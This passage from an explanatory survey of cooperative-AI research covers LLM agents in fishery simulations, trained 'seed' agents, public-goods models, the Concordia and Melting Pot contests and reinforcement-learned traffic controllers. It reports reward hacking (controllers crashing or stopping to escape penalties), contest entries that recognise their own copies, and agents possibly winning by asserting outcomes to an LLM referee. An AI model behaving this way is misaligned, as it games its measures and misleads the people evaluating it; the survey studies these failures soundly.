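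Discussion made up for some of this weakness. When the researchers removed the group chat for four of the better models, over-use of the resource rose by 22%. With the chat, most groups agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But these agreements were vulnerable to outsiders. In one experiment, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to care only about its own profit. Across the three stories, the share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%. In some of the surviving runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

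### Asking "what if everybody did that?"

People often judge an action by imagining everyone doing it, which philosophers call universalisation. Piatti and colleagues tried to bring this reasoning into the simulation by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the sentence was a warning that the lake's fish population would shrink the next month if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons.

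Groups lasted four months longer on average with this sentence. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral agents had depleted the lake in the first month of every run, but now sustained it for 12 months in every run. Llama-2-13B groups still depleted it in the first month. Curvo and colleagues later saw the same improvement with GPT-4o-mini, from one month to 12.

It's less clear that moral reasoning produced the improvement. The simulation filled in the number of tons in the sentence, which was the largest sustainable catch at that moment, and many models had been miscalculating that number. The agent also didn't have to judge anything. The sentence could have worked simply as a hint, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the hint from that of the moral idea.

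### Newer models on a harsher lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put eight newer models on a lake where the agents could starve. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, can save what it doesn't use, and drops out for good if it runs short. Five agents need 35 tons between them and the lake can supply 50, so nobody has to starve. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, such as a limit on catches, and adopt them by majority vote. The table counts runs out of five:

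| | Lasted 12 rounds | Nobody starved | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Qwen 3.5 Flash** | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Qwen 3.5 122B** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Mistral Small 4** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without laws, 29 of the 40 runs reached the last round, 21 of them without starvation. The need for food makes these scores hard to compare with GovSim's, but some newer models clearly fail. Most of the eight models were small or mid-sized, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

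The models also failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and depleted the lake after two or three. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average fewer than two of its five agents survived to the end. Some starved even though the lake could have fed everyone. A tester who measured only the fish stock would have given Mistral Large 3 a perfect score.

With laws, the number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30. This result is encouraging but tentative, because after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 21% of the time. When Rehm shrank the lake until it could no longer feed five agents, laws hardly helped. The agents drafted many laws that would have removed members from the group, but voted those laws down. Letting the models reason at length raised the number of runs without starvation from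 1 to 11 out of 40, but all 11 involved removing members, and a removed agent doesn't count as starved.

Rehm then kept one removal law fixed and varied only a note attached to the ballot. Without a note, agents on the shrunken lake voted for their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% with a note about their duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling them to act in their own interest. Prompting can evidently make an agent very cooperative, but anyone who writes a later prompt can reverse the effect.

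### Training a cooperative agent

In a mixed group, an owner controls only some of the agents. Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups in the original lake scenario with DeepSeek-V3, which always sustained the fishery when it played with copies of itself, and GPT-4o-mini, whose fishery always collapsed. One DeepSeek agent among four copies of GPT-4o-mini couldn't prevent collapse, because the agents fish before they first talk, and by then few fish were left. Four DeepSeek agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the fishery for all 12 months. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month, then agreed to a lower limit in the chat and kept to it. But when four copies of GPT-4-turbo, which also never failed on their own, were grouped with GPT-4o-mini, the fishery collapsed after about four months.

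Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, set out to train an agent for this role, which they call a seed agent. They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether the team plays black (cooperate) or red (defect). Each team's points are:

| | Other team plays black | Other team plays red |
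|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 3 | −6 |
| **Red** | 6 | −3 |

Playing red earns a team 3 more points than playing black, whatever the other team does. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count for 3, 5 and 10 times as many points, so a game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Two teams that always cooperate by playing black earn 150 points between them.

Hsing and colleagues first compared seven models to find a good teacher and a weak student. Kimi-K2 had the highest average joint score, 127, and Qwen3-14B the lowest, 25. They then generated 10,000 games in which Kimi-K2 wrote example answers. They told it to respond to what teammates had said, base its arguments on the good of both teams, and end with a vote to cooperate. The games used five stories, including a climate fund, a vaccine-sharing scheme and an election.

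A filter chose the answers used to train the student, Qwen3-14B. It favoured games in which the team cooperated, the joint score was high and the other team became more cooperative. It also favoured teams that cooperated straight after the other side had defected, and it removed answers that argued for retaliation. The student learned to imitate how a cooperative speaker argues and votes by predicting the remaining answers word by word. Unlike reinforcement learning, this training did not reward it for winning games. The student's scores on standard tests of mathematics and programming hardly changed.

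### What the seeds changed

The researchers tested the seeds in three versions of the game that the training had left out: a trade war, a dispute over computer chips and a bare version with only the points. They also ran a test in which the seeds could announce a recommendation but give no reasons. The table shows how often teams cooperated:

| Seeds in a team of five | Normal discussion | Seeds give no reasons |
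|---|---|---|
| **0** | 25% | – |
| **1** | 62% | 38% |
| **2** | 82% | 44% |
| **3** | 89% | 50% |
| **4** | 98% | 50% |
| **5** | 96% | – |

Three seeds can outvote their two teammates, so the lower rows are weak evidence about persuasion. A single seed has only one vote in five, but it more than doubled the cooperation rate. In groups with one seed, untrained teammates switched from red to black 61 times after the discussion and from black to red 28 times.

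Hsing and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that the seeds' arguments cause the cooperation. But four seeds that always voted black would have won every vote, whatever they were allowed to say. Their teams cooperated only half the time, so the seeds themselves must often have voted red. Perhaps Qwen3-14B needs to write out the argument to reach a cooperative vote. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments on teammates.

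When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on general reasoning problems instead of cooperative examples, one such agent raised cooperation from 25% to 41%, and adding more didn't help. Some of the effect of one seed may therefore come from having any different agent in the team, or from chance. The rest seems to come from the cooperative examples. Kimi-K2, prompted to cooperate rather than fine-tuned, influenced its teammates less than the seed it had taught, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompt did at least as well as the seed.

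These averages combine stories with very different results. In a separate set of five runs, one seeded cooperator raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the dispute over chips, but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war. One seed had a larger effect in bigger teams, raising cooperation from 40–60% to 98–100% among 10 or 15 agents. Seeds also raised cooperation among teammates running on other models, though more reliably with Llama than with Mistral.

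Once teams with three seeds were cooperating in every round, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents. Cooperation fell to 82.5%, still far above the usual 25%. The new agents could see that the team had been cooperating, so they may have followed the precedent without accepting the reasons for it.

The same method can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for it and put that agent in a team of Llama agents, where cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

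### What cooperation cost the team

In the main experiments, according to the paper, the other team defected in every round. A team that cooperates against such an opponent loses 6 points an ordinary round instead of 3. Over a whole game, it ends with −150 points instead of −75, and the opponent with 150 instead of −75. The joint score improves from −150 to 0, but the cooperating team pays for it and the defectors collect more than the whole gain. (At least one follow-up test seems to have used a different opponent. Teams with three or four seeds that gave no reasons cooperated in half the rounds, and the joint score was 0, which is impossible if the other side always defects.)

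A planner who cares only about the total would welcome this result, but the owner of an agent on the cooperating team would not. Axelrod advised players to retaliate against a defection, and the filter trained the seeds not to. The cooperation rate in the table therefore partly measures how readily a team lets itself be exploited.

### From team debates to private trades

Sugarscape is a 1996 simulation in which agents gather sugar and spice on a grid. In Hsing and colleagues' version, 100 agents need both goods to survive, but half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster. They meet in pairs, negotiate a trade in private, and can then break the agreement.

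The main result compares two uniform populations in which every agent was prompted to exploit others. In the population made up entirely of trained Qwen3-14B agents, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade and the survival rate was 85%. In the population with no trained agents, the figures were 21.6% and 13%. The training had used only the Red-Black Game, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can carry over to a new setting and withstand a selfish prompt. It provides no evidence that cooperation spreads, because neither population mixed trained and untrained agents.

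For that, the researchers put trained agents with an altruistic prompt among untrained agents with a neutral one. The table shows how often two untrained agents completed a trade with each other:

| Share of seeds | Whole run | Steps 61–80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| **20%** | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| **40%** | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| **50%** | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Untrained agents completed 76–83% of their trades with seeds, but they treated one another no better until seeds made up half the population. Even then, the improvement over the whole run was small. It was larger late in the run, though fewer agents were still alive by then.

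Hsing and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Red-Black Game to how the agents communicate. In a team debate, every agent hears the seed's argument before voting. In Sugarscape, an untrained agent may have several bad encounters before it meets a seed. Agents revise their written beliefs after each encounter, and those with few successful trades became more self-interested. An operator would probably need far more seeds in a marketplace of private deals than in a committee.

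### When cooperative AI changes nothing

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about agents that simply cooperate. Their study uses no language models. It simulates 1,024 "players" who stand for people, each defined only by a probability of contributing to a common pot. Each player plays a public goods game like CoopEval's with four others, some of whom may be AI agents. A contribution is again 1 point, but the pot is multiplied by a factor r.

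Players who score well leave more copies in the next generation, and copies occasionally mutate to a new random probability. Hintze and Adami tested three policies for the AI agents, running this process 100 times per condition for 10,000 generations each time.

Under one policy, the AI agents always had to contribute. To see what this does to a player's incentives, let N be the number of contributors among the other four. A player who contributes gets r(N + 1)/5 − 1 points, and one who doesn't gets rN/5. The difference is

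r/5 − 1.

N cancels out, as an example with r = 3 shows. If no one else contributes, a player gets −0.4 by contributing and 0 by keeping the point. If four AI agents contribute, the player gets 2 by contributing and 2.4 by keeping the point. The AI agents raise everyone's payoff, but contributing still leaves the player 0.4 points worse off than keeping the point. Contributing is worthwhile only when r reaches 5, with or without the AI agents, and the simulated players evolved accordingly.

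Another policy let each player set how often the AI agents around it contributed. The players evolved to keep their own points and make the AI agents contribute. This took no points from the players, because the AI agents contributed their own.

The third policy made the AI agents copy the player. Now a player who contributes brings other contributions along. If a share ρ of the four neighbours are AI agents, one contribution becomes 1 + 4ρ on average, and the player gets back r(1 + 4ρ)/5 points for the 1 it paid. Contributing is worthwhile when

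r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

With no AI agents, the threshold is 5, as before. It falls to about 1.7 if half the neighbours are AI agents, and to 1 if all of them are. In the simulations, cooperation emerged close to the predicted thresholds.

This is a cooperation mechanism built into the agents. It resembles a player who commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, and it makes the selfish choice and the cooperative choice the same. The lower threshold also depends on who supplies the AI agents' points. The model subtracts only the player's own point from its payoff, and no one supplies the points the AI agents contribute. If the player had to supply points for the agents that copy it, its contribution would grow by the same factor as the return, 1 + 4ρ, and the threshold would go back to 5. Hintze and Adami themselves note another idealisation, which is that the AI agents copy the player perfectly,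 whereas a real agent would have to infer from past behaviour what the player is about to do.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hsing and colleagues' seed agent changed its teammates' behaviour, while Hintze and Adami's AI agents that always contributed had no effect on the players around them. This is mainly because the two simulations allow behaviour to change in different ways. In the first, untrained agents can read an argument and change their vote, and nothing happens to a model that scores badly. In the second, players can't read anything, and a behaviour spreads only if it earns more than the alternatives.

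Each result would probably disappear under the other study's assumptions. A seed agent placed among Hintze and Adami's players would be just one more agent that always contributes, because the other players couldn't respond to what it said. If the owners of Hsing and colleagues' agents kept switching to whichever model earned more, as in CoopEval's simulation of spreading models, they would soon replace seed agents that lose 6 points a round to a defecting opponent. Persuasion may matter more during a single negotiation, when the models are fixed, while earnings may matter more over the months in which companies choose and replace models.

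The games also differ in who can free-ride. In a public goods game, a player who keeps its point gains at the others' expense, but members of a Red-Black team share one score, so a member who votes red gains nothing over its teammates. This difference seems to matter less. Hsing and colleagues also tried a public goods game without team votes, and untrained agents' average contributions rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of seeds increased from zero to four.

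Other evolutionary models don't always produce the same results as Hintze and Adami's. In *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues compared AI agents that help everybody with AI agents that help only selected partners. The unconditional helpers increased cooperation more in slow-moving societies, where differences in payoff affect people's behaviour only moderately, while the selective ones increased it more in fast-moving societies. How strongly people respond to payoffs is therefore a crucial assumption, and it has to come from outside the simulation.

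The Michigan State study involved no people, although the university's news article, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), describes AI agents that "override natural human greed". Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) did test people in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, using an online public goods game with three participants and one bot in each group. They conclude that cooperation depended on how group members behaved, not on whether one was a bot. If that holds more widely, whether an agent always cooperates or responds to its partners matters more than whether people know it is an AI. A seed that argues for cooperation but stops cooperating with a team that exploits it would combine the two approaches. Hsing and colleagues' filter removed that kind of reasoning from the training data.

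## Testing agents with partners they have not met: the Concordia contest

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both always sustained the fishery with copies of themselves, but only DeepSeek-V3 still did so when a GPT-4o-mini agent joined the group. Testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with, is called self-play. Testing it with partners built or trained separately is called cross-play, and the two models differed only in this second kind of test. A company that releases an agent can rarely choose which partners it will meet, so it needs the cross-play result.

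### Habits that only training partners share

Suppose two agents each pick a colour without seeing the other's choice. Each scores 1 point if both pick red or both pick blue, 0.9 if both pick green, and nothing if they differ. Agents that learn together by trial and error will probably settle on red or blue, whichever works first, and then score 1 every time. An agent from another training run is equally likely to have settled on the other colour, so agents from different runs average 0.5 together. Agents that always pick green score 0.9 with one another, whether or not they trained together. A tester who used only self-play, pairing agents with those they trained with, would rank the green agents last.

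To detect the problem, researchers train the same kind of agent several times and pair agents from different runs. They subtract the average score of these mixed pairs from that of partners trained together. The gap is 0.5 for the red and blue agents and 0 for the green ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used this cross-play test and proposed a training method that discourages arbitrary habits. In the colour example, the method amounts to randomly swapping the labels "red" and "blue" for one partner during training. Settling on red then earns only 0.5 on average, so the agents learn to pick green.

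*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) warns that agents trained with the same method may still have some implicit knowledge of one another because they share an architecture. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes a harder test, which pairs agents whose developers implemented the same method in different ways.

In mixed-motive settings there is a further danger. An agent that has trained only among cooperators has never had to deal with a defector.

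### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a large set of tests for reinforcement-learning agents. Developers can train their agents in a game world for as long as they like. Testers then put these agents, the focal population, in the same world with a background population that was held out of training, so the two have never met. The first version had over 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 game worlds.

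Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore tests both cases. In visitor mode, the background agents are in the majority, and the focal agents usually have to fit in with their customs. In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. Another mode fills every place with copies of a single agent, to show what happens if everyone behaves as it does. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

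### Cleaning the river

In Clean Up, one of the games, seven players each earn 1 point for every apple they pick. A nearby river steadily fills with pollution. The dirtier it gets, the more slowly the apples grow, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather somebody else did it.

In one scenario, five focal agents play with two background agents, each of which cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning:

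| Focal agents cleaning | Other cleaners each background agent sees | Background agents' response |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | Pick apples |
| **One** | 1 | Pick apples |
| **Two** | 2 | Join in |
| **One returns to the orchard** | 2 | Keep cleaning |
| **Both have returned** | 1 | Stop cleaning |

In the fourth row, each background agent sees the remaining focal agent and the other background agent. The focal group therefore has to send two cleaners at first, but then needs only one. If that one also leaves, the group has to send two again.

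Another scenario has six focal agents and only one of these background agents. Two cleaners are usually most efficient, so focal agents may have learned to go back to the orchard whenever they see more than two. This habit is sensible among themselves, but when two focal agents clean here, the background agent joins as a third. If one focal agent then leaves, the background agent sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and a single cleaner can't keep up with the pollution. The focal agents do best if they accept that three players will clean.

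A high score doesn't always require cooperation. When three focal agents visit four background agents that do little except clean, Leibo and colleagues say the focal agents score highest by free riding, eating apples while the others work. The researchers suggest also measuring the background agents' rewards, to show whether the focal agents do well at others' expense.

They tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that was rewarded for the group's average. In two of the games, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in self-play, but with strangers they scored much closer to random play. These versions had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. In one cooking scenario that Agapiou and colleagues ran with unfamiliar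 partners, an agent that acted at random outscored all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

### From pixels to conversation

Melting Pot's agents see an image of their surroundings and move around, but they can't talk. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied the same design to LLM agents. The contest took place at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, and used Concordia, a Google DeepMind framework for text simulations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, compares these simulated worlds to tabletop role-playing games.

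As in those games, a game master runs the world. Each agent reads a description of what it can perceive and writes, in ordinary language, what it wants to do. The game master, which relies on a language model, decides what happens, announces the event and tells the agents what they observe next. A language model also turns the outcome into points. In one haggling game, an agent playing a fruit seller admitted that her apples were bruised, asked for 1.5 coins each and then lowered the price to 1.25.

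The contest had five types of scenario:

| Scenario | What the agents do | Source of tension |
|---|---|---|
| **Pub coordination** | Friends choose where to meet, and pubs may close unexpectedly | They prefer different pubs |
| **Haggling** | Merchants bargain over fruit | Holding out for a better price can lose the deal |
| **Labour action** | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | Anyone who keeps working still earns a wage |
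| **Reality show** | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | They can break their promises |
| **State formation** | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | The elders also have to satisfy their own villagers |

The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. Participants wrote only the code around the model, such as prompts, memory and calculations, so a richer team couldn't win by paying for a better model. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different partners, times, places and numbers of players.

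In resident scenarios, most players ran the entrant's code and the rest were background agents, while in visitor scenarios most players were background agents. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In both modes, scores measured how well the entrant's own agents did, from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Some test scenarios included uncooperative partners to catch agents that cooperated with everybody.

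### Which scenarios went badly

The agents' average score was 0.43 overall but almost 0.9 in one scenario. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a short account by the organisers, reports that 15 entries did better than the best ready-made agent. But Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than their "rational agent" baseline, so chance could explain the other entries' better results.

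Before the contest, the organisers labelled each type of scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Scores were 10–20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

These labels largely coincide with the scenario types, so it is hard to tell how much they explain. "Persuasion" applied to every type except haggling, "coordination" only to the pub scenarios, and "following conventions" only to the reality show scenarios. Low scores under "coordination" could therefore reflect some other difficulty in choosing a pub.

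### How the ranking worked

The settings varied too much for Smith and colleagues to compare raw scores across scenarios. They used Elo ratings instead, a system from chess that turns a record of wins and losses between pairs into one number per player. On the usual Elo scale, a player with rating A should beat a player with rating B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

After the first round, the leading agent, Megamind, had a rating of 1588 and the baseline had 1477, so Megamind should do better than the baseline about 65% of the time. The seventh-placed agent had 1553, and Megamind should beat it only 55% of the time, so small differences in rank near the top meant very little.

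The top five agents and the baseline then played one another in a cross-play final. Megamind fell to last place with a rating of 1433, below the baseline. An agent by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with 1561 after coming fourth in the first round. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while Cha's agent looked for common ground among the other players and still pursued its own profit. Cha's approach may work better with strong partners, but a final with six agents is weak evidence for that.

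The rankings also depended on how they were calculated. Smith and colleagues recalculated them with several voting rules, which treat each result as a ballot. In the final, these rules gave the same top three as Elo but put Megamind fourth. In the first round, they placed Cha's agent anywhere from second to thirteenth.

### What a high score shows

An agent needs to be willing to cooperate with strangers and able to work out what cooperation would be in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a simulated worker who doesn't join a strike may be selfish, or may not have understood that the strike needs one more person.

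Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that agents could achieve their own goals only by finding mutual gains. A skilled selfish agent should then behave much like a skilled considerate one. A high score is therefore evidence of skill, but little evidence of how the agent would behave if it could gain more by cheating.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text and participants complained that their agents said one thing and did another. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the scenarios they knew.

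The earlier Melting Pot contest of 2023 had a similar problem. It used four games, including Clean Up, and 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best existing algorithm (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Beyond the high score*) later estimated how likely each entry was to succeed when a scenario required a particular cooperative skill and when it didn't. High-scoring entries stood out in scenarios that didn't require these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team wrote its agents' behaviour by hand for the specific games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading entries benefited from a weakness in the test, but their estimates are uncertain because some of the skills appeared in only a few scenarios.

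A tester could separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its skill by asking it, outside the game, what the other players want and what each choice would lead to. Piatti and colleagues similarly asked models on their own how many fish they would catch. The tester could then change the payoffs so that when the agent cooperates, it helps the others but lowers its own payoff. If the agent describes the situation correctly and still defects, it probably doesn't lack skill.

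It would also help to count what the partners earn, as Leibo and colleagues suggest. Two Concordia entries tried to recognise copies of themselves and cooperate with them, which could raise an agent's score in resident mode without helping other agents. These entries came 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round, so the tactic evidently wasn't enough to win.

### When the referee is a language model

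In CoopEval, software looked up each result in a fixed table of payoffs. Concordia's game master interprets what an agent writes, so agents can try actions the designers never thought of. However, the game master could misread an action or give different rulings on the same one.

The game master could also reward confident writing. Suppose one agent writes that it convinces the village elder to sign the treaty, and another writes that it will explain the advantages and ask for a signature. If the game master accepts the first statement as fact, that agent gets the treaty signed without making an argument. In the results, this would look like skill at persuasion, the ability that best distinguished the top agents from the baseline. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

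Smith and colleagues had a language model rate the agents' transcripts for traits such as fairness and empathy, and higher ratings went with higher scores. This is weak support, because the rater and the game master might favour the same style of writing. A stronger check would be to have people review a sample of the game master's rulings, or to have a game master based on a different model judge the same actions. Smith and colleagues could afford to report results for only one model.

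### Contests with newer models

Every entry ran on Gemma 2, so the finalists differed only in the code around the model. Partners an agent meets after deployment may run on different models. Gemma 2 is also much less capable than the models of 2026, so the contest is better evidence about how to test agents than about how current ones behave.

The closest successor is the NeurIPS 2025 contest described in *MindGames* (2026). Its games test whether LLM agents can work out what others believe and are likely to do ("theory of mind"), so they measure skill at reading other players more directly than willingness to cooperate. CoopEval pairs newer models with one another, but its prompts state the rules and payoffs, which leaves much less for the agents to work out. Nobody seems to have tested the strongest current models with both unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar partners, as Concordia did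 with earlier ones, so it isn't clear how many of the 2024 failures were due to Gemma 2 itself.

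## From simulator to motorway: automated cars that smooth traffic

The fishery and the Concordia villages existed only in software, so nobody could compare the results with a real lake or alliance. Researchers have made that comparison for traffic. They trained a speed controller in a simulator, installed it in 100 cars and filmed the traffic on a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars drove among ordinary commuters, so the trial also tested the controller with unfamiliar partners.

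### How stop-and-go waves form

Dense traffic can come to a halt with no accident or roadworks ahead. Suppose one driver slows by 2 km/h. By the time the driver behind reacts, the gap has shrunk, so he or she has to brake slightly harder to restore it. If each driver's drop in speed is 10% larger than that of the driver ahead, the drop reaches about 13 km/h after twenty cars and 35 km/h after thirty. Cars leave the front of the slow patch while others join the back, so the patch travels backwards along the road although every car moves forwards.

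Japanese researchers led by Yuki Sugiyama produced such a wave in 2008 with 22 cars on a 230-metre circuit. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a news item in the maths magazine Plus, the cars flowed smoothly at 30 km/h at first. Then a wave developed that brought some almost to a stop, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front. The circuit had one lane and no junctions, so ordinary driving alone caused the wave.

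One car can absorb a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. If the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 m/s and 20 seconds at 5 m/s, a follower that holds 10 m/s drops back 100 metres during the fast phase and regains them during the slow phase. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, and so can the cars behind it. But it needs a large gap in front, which other drivers may move into.

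### One steady car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment on a 260-metre ring and added a car that could damp the waves. They told the other drivers to behave as in rush hour and to close any gap that opened. Once a wave had formed, the special car began to drive steadily. In one run, software held a speed that the researchers had chosen. In another, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In the last run, software worked out the average speed from the car's own previous 38 seconds. Fuel use is in litres per 100 km, averaged over all the cars:

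| Steady car | Cars | Fuel with waves | Fuel with steady car | Change in cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software, chosen speed** | 21 | 24.6 | 14.1 (−42.5%) | +14.1% |
| **Trained human driver** | 21 | 21.8 | 17.0 (−22.1%) | +9.8% |
| **Software, estimated speed** | 22 | 29.0 | 20.9 (−28.1%) | −2.5% |

In the first two runs, the waves came back when the special car returned to normal driving. This is strong evidence that the steady driving caused the improvement. The human driver's result suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on automation.

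These percentages are best-case figures, however, because they compare the waves with the best part of each run. When Stern and colleagues raised the chosen speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could flow, a wave returned and fuel use rose from 14.1 to 17.7 litres. A ring is also an extreme case. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway.

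### A simulator built from recorded drives

The CIRCLES consortium ran the motorway trial. Its members include the University of California, Berkeley, and Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers universities. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team has more than 60 researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues describe how they trained and tested the controller.

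The team had previously used detailed traffic simulators, which are slow and need extensive calibration. Researchers have to adjust the road layout, driving styles and lane changes until the simulated traffic resembles the real traffic. For the new simulator, the team drove a car with recording equipment along 14.5 km of Interstate 24 and logged its speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the simulator, a leading car replays one of these recordings, and the car in training and 24 simulated human drivers follow it in a single lane.

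This shortcut works because drivers react mainly to the car in front. The traffic ahead would have behaved in much the same way whatever the trained car did, so a recording can stand in for it. The drivers behind do react, so they need a model. Jang and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap ahead, and s* is the gap the driver wants. A and δ are constants. On an empty road, the car accelerates until v reaches v₀. In traffic, the last term makes it brake when the gap is too small, and s* grows when the car closes in on the one ahead. Jang and colleagues chose settings that make small disturbances grow from car to car, because otherwise the simulated drivers would have smoothed out the waves themselves.

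The training data could be narrow. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same kind of simulator and trained its controller on random 50-second pieces of only four recordings, all with plenty of waves. The controller still worked on recordings that were not in its training data.

### What the reward had to include

The controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. Jang and colleagues' first reward penalised only the car's own fuel use and strong acceleration. In simulation, the cars opened large gaps, or crashed because crashing ended the penalties. Adding a penalty for gaps outside a set range didn't solve the problem. Most of these controllers made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for their own car saved none for the traffic as a whole.

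The next version also counted the fuel that the 24 cars behind used. The crashes stopped, and the whole group travelled 20% further per gallon. The trained car itself travelled 27% further per gallon, so it didn't use extra fuel to help the others. This makes the problem much easier than a prisoner's dilemma. But the team also lengthened the time horizon in this version, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from including the other cars.

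The reward for the motorway trial was, at each moment,

1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P.

The car's acceleration is a, and E is the average fuel use of the car and those behind it. P is 1 if the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty. The limit on large gaps matters because, as Jang and colleagues point out, the easiest way to save fuel is to stop. The formula accounts for throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour, only through v_target, a speed recommended by a central server whose software aims to keep traffic flowing as well as to save fuel.

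### What each car knew and could do

Earlier versions of the controller set the car's acceleration directly. The version in the trial could change only the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) on the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down for the car in front. The controller also had no data on the distance to the car ahead, only on whether there was one within about 80 metres. Accepting these restrictions let the researchers use nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

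Each controller received its car's speed, recent accelerations and current settings, and the server's target speed. In slower traffic it also received target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead. The server used coarse data about three minutes old, mainly speeds averaged across all lanes over stretches of 500–800 metres. The cars didn't communicate with one another.

Safety didn't depend on the neural network, because the factory cruise control still braked for the car in front and a person sat at the wheel. A rule also kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The researchers used separate networks for speeds above and below 60 mph. In simulation, the low-speed network slowed free-flowing traffic by 28–34%, which would have saved fuel but angered other drivers.

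### A week on Interstate 24

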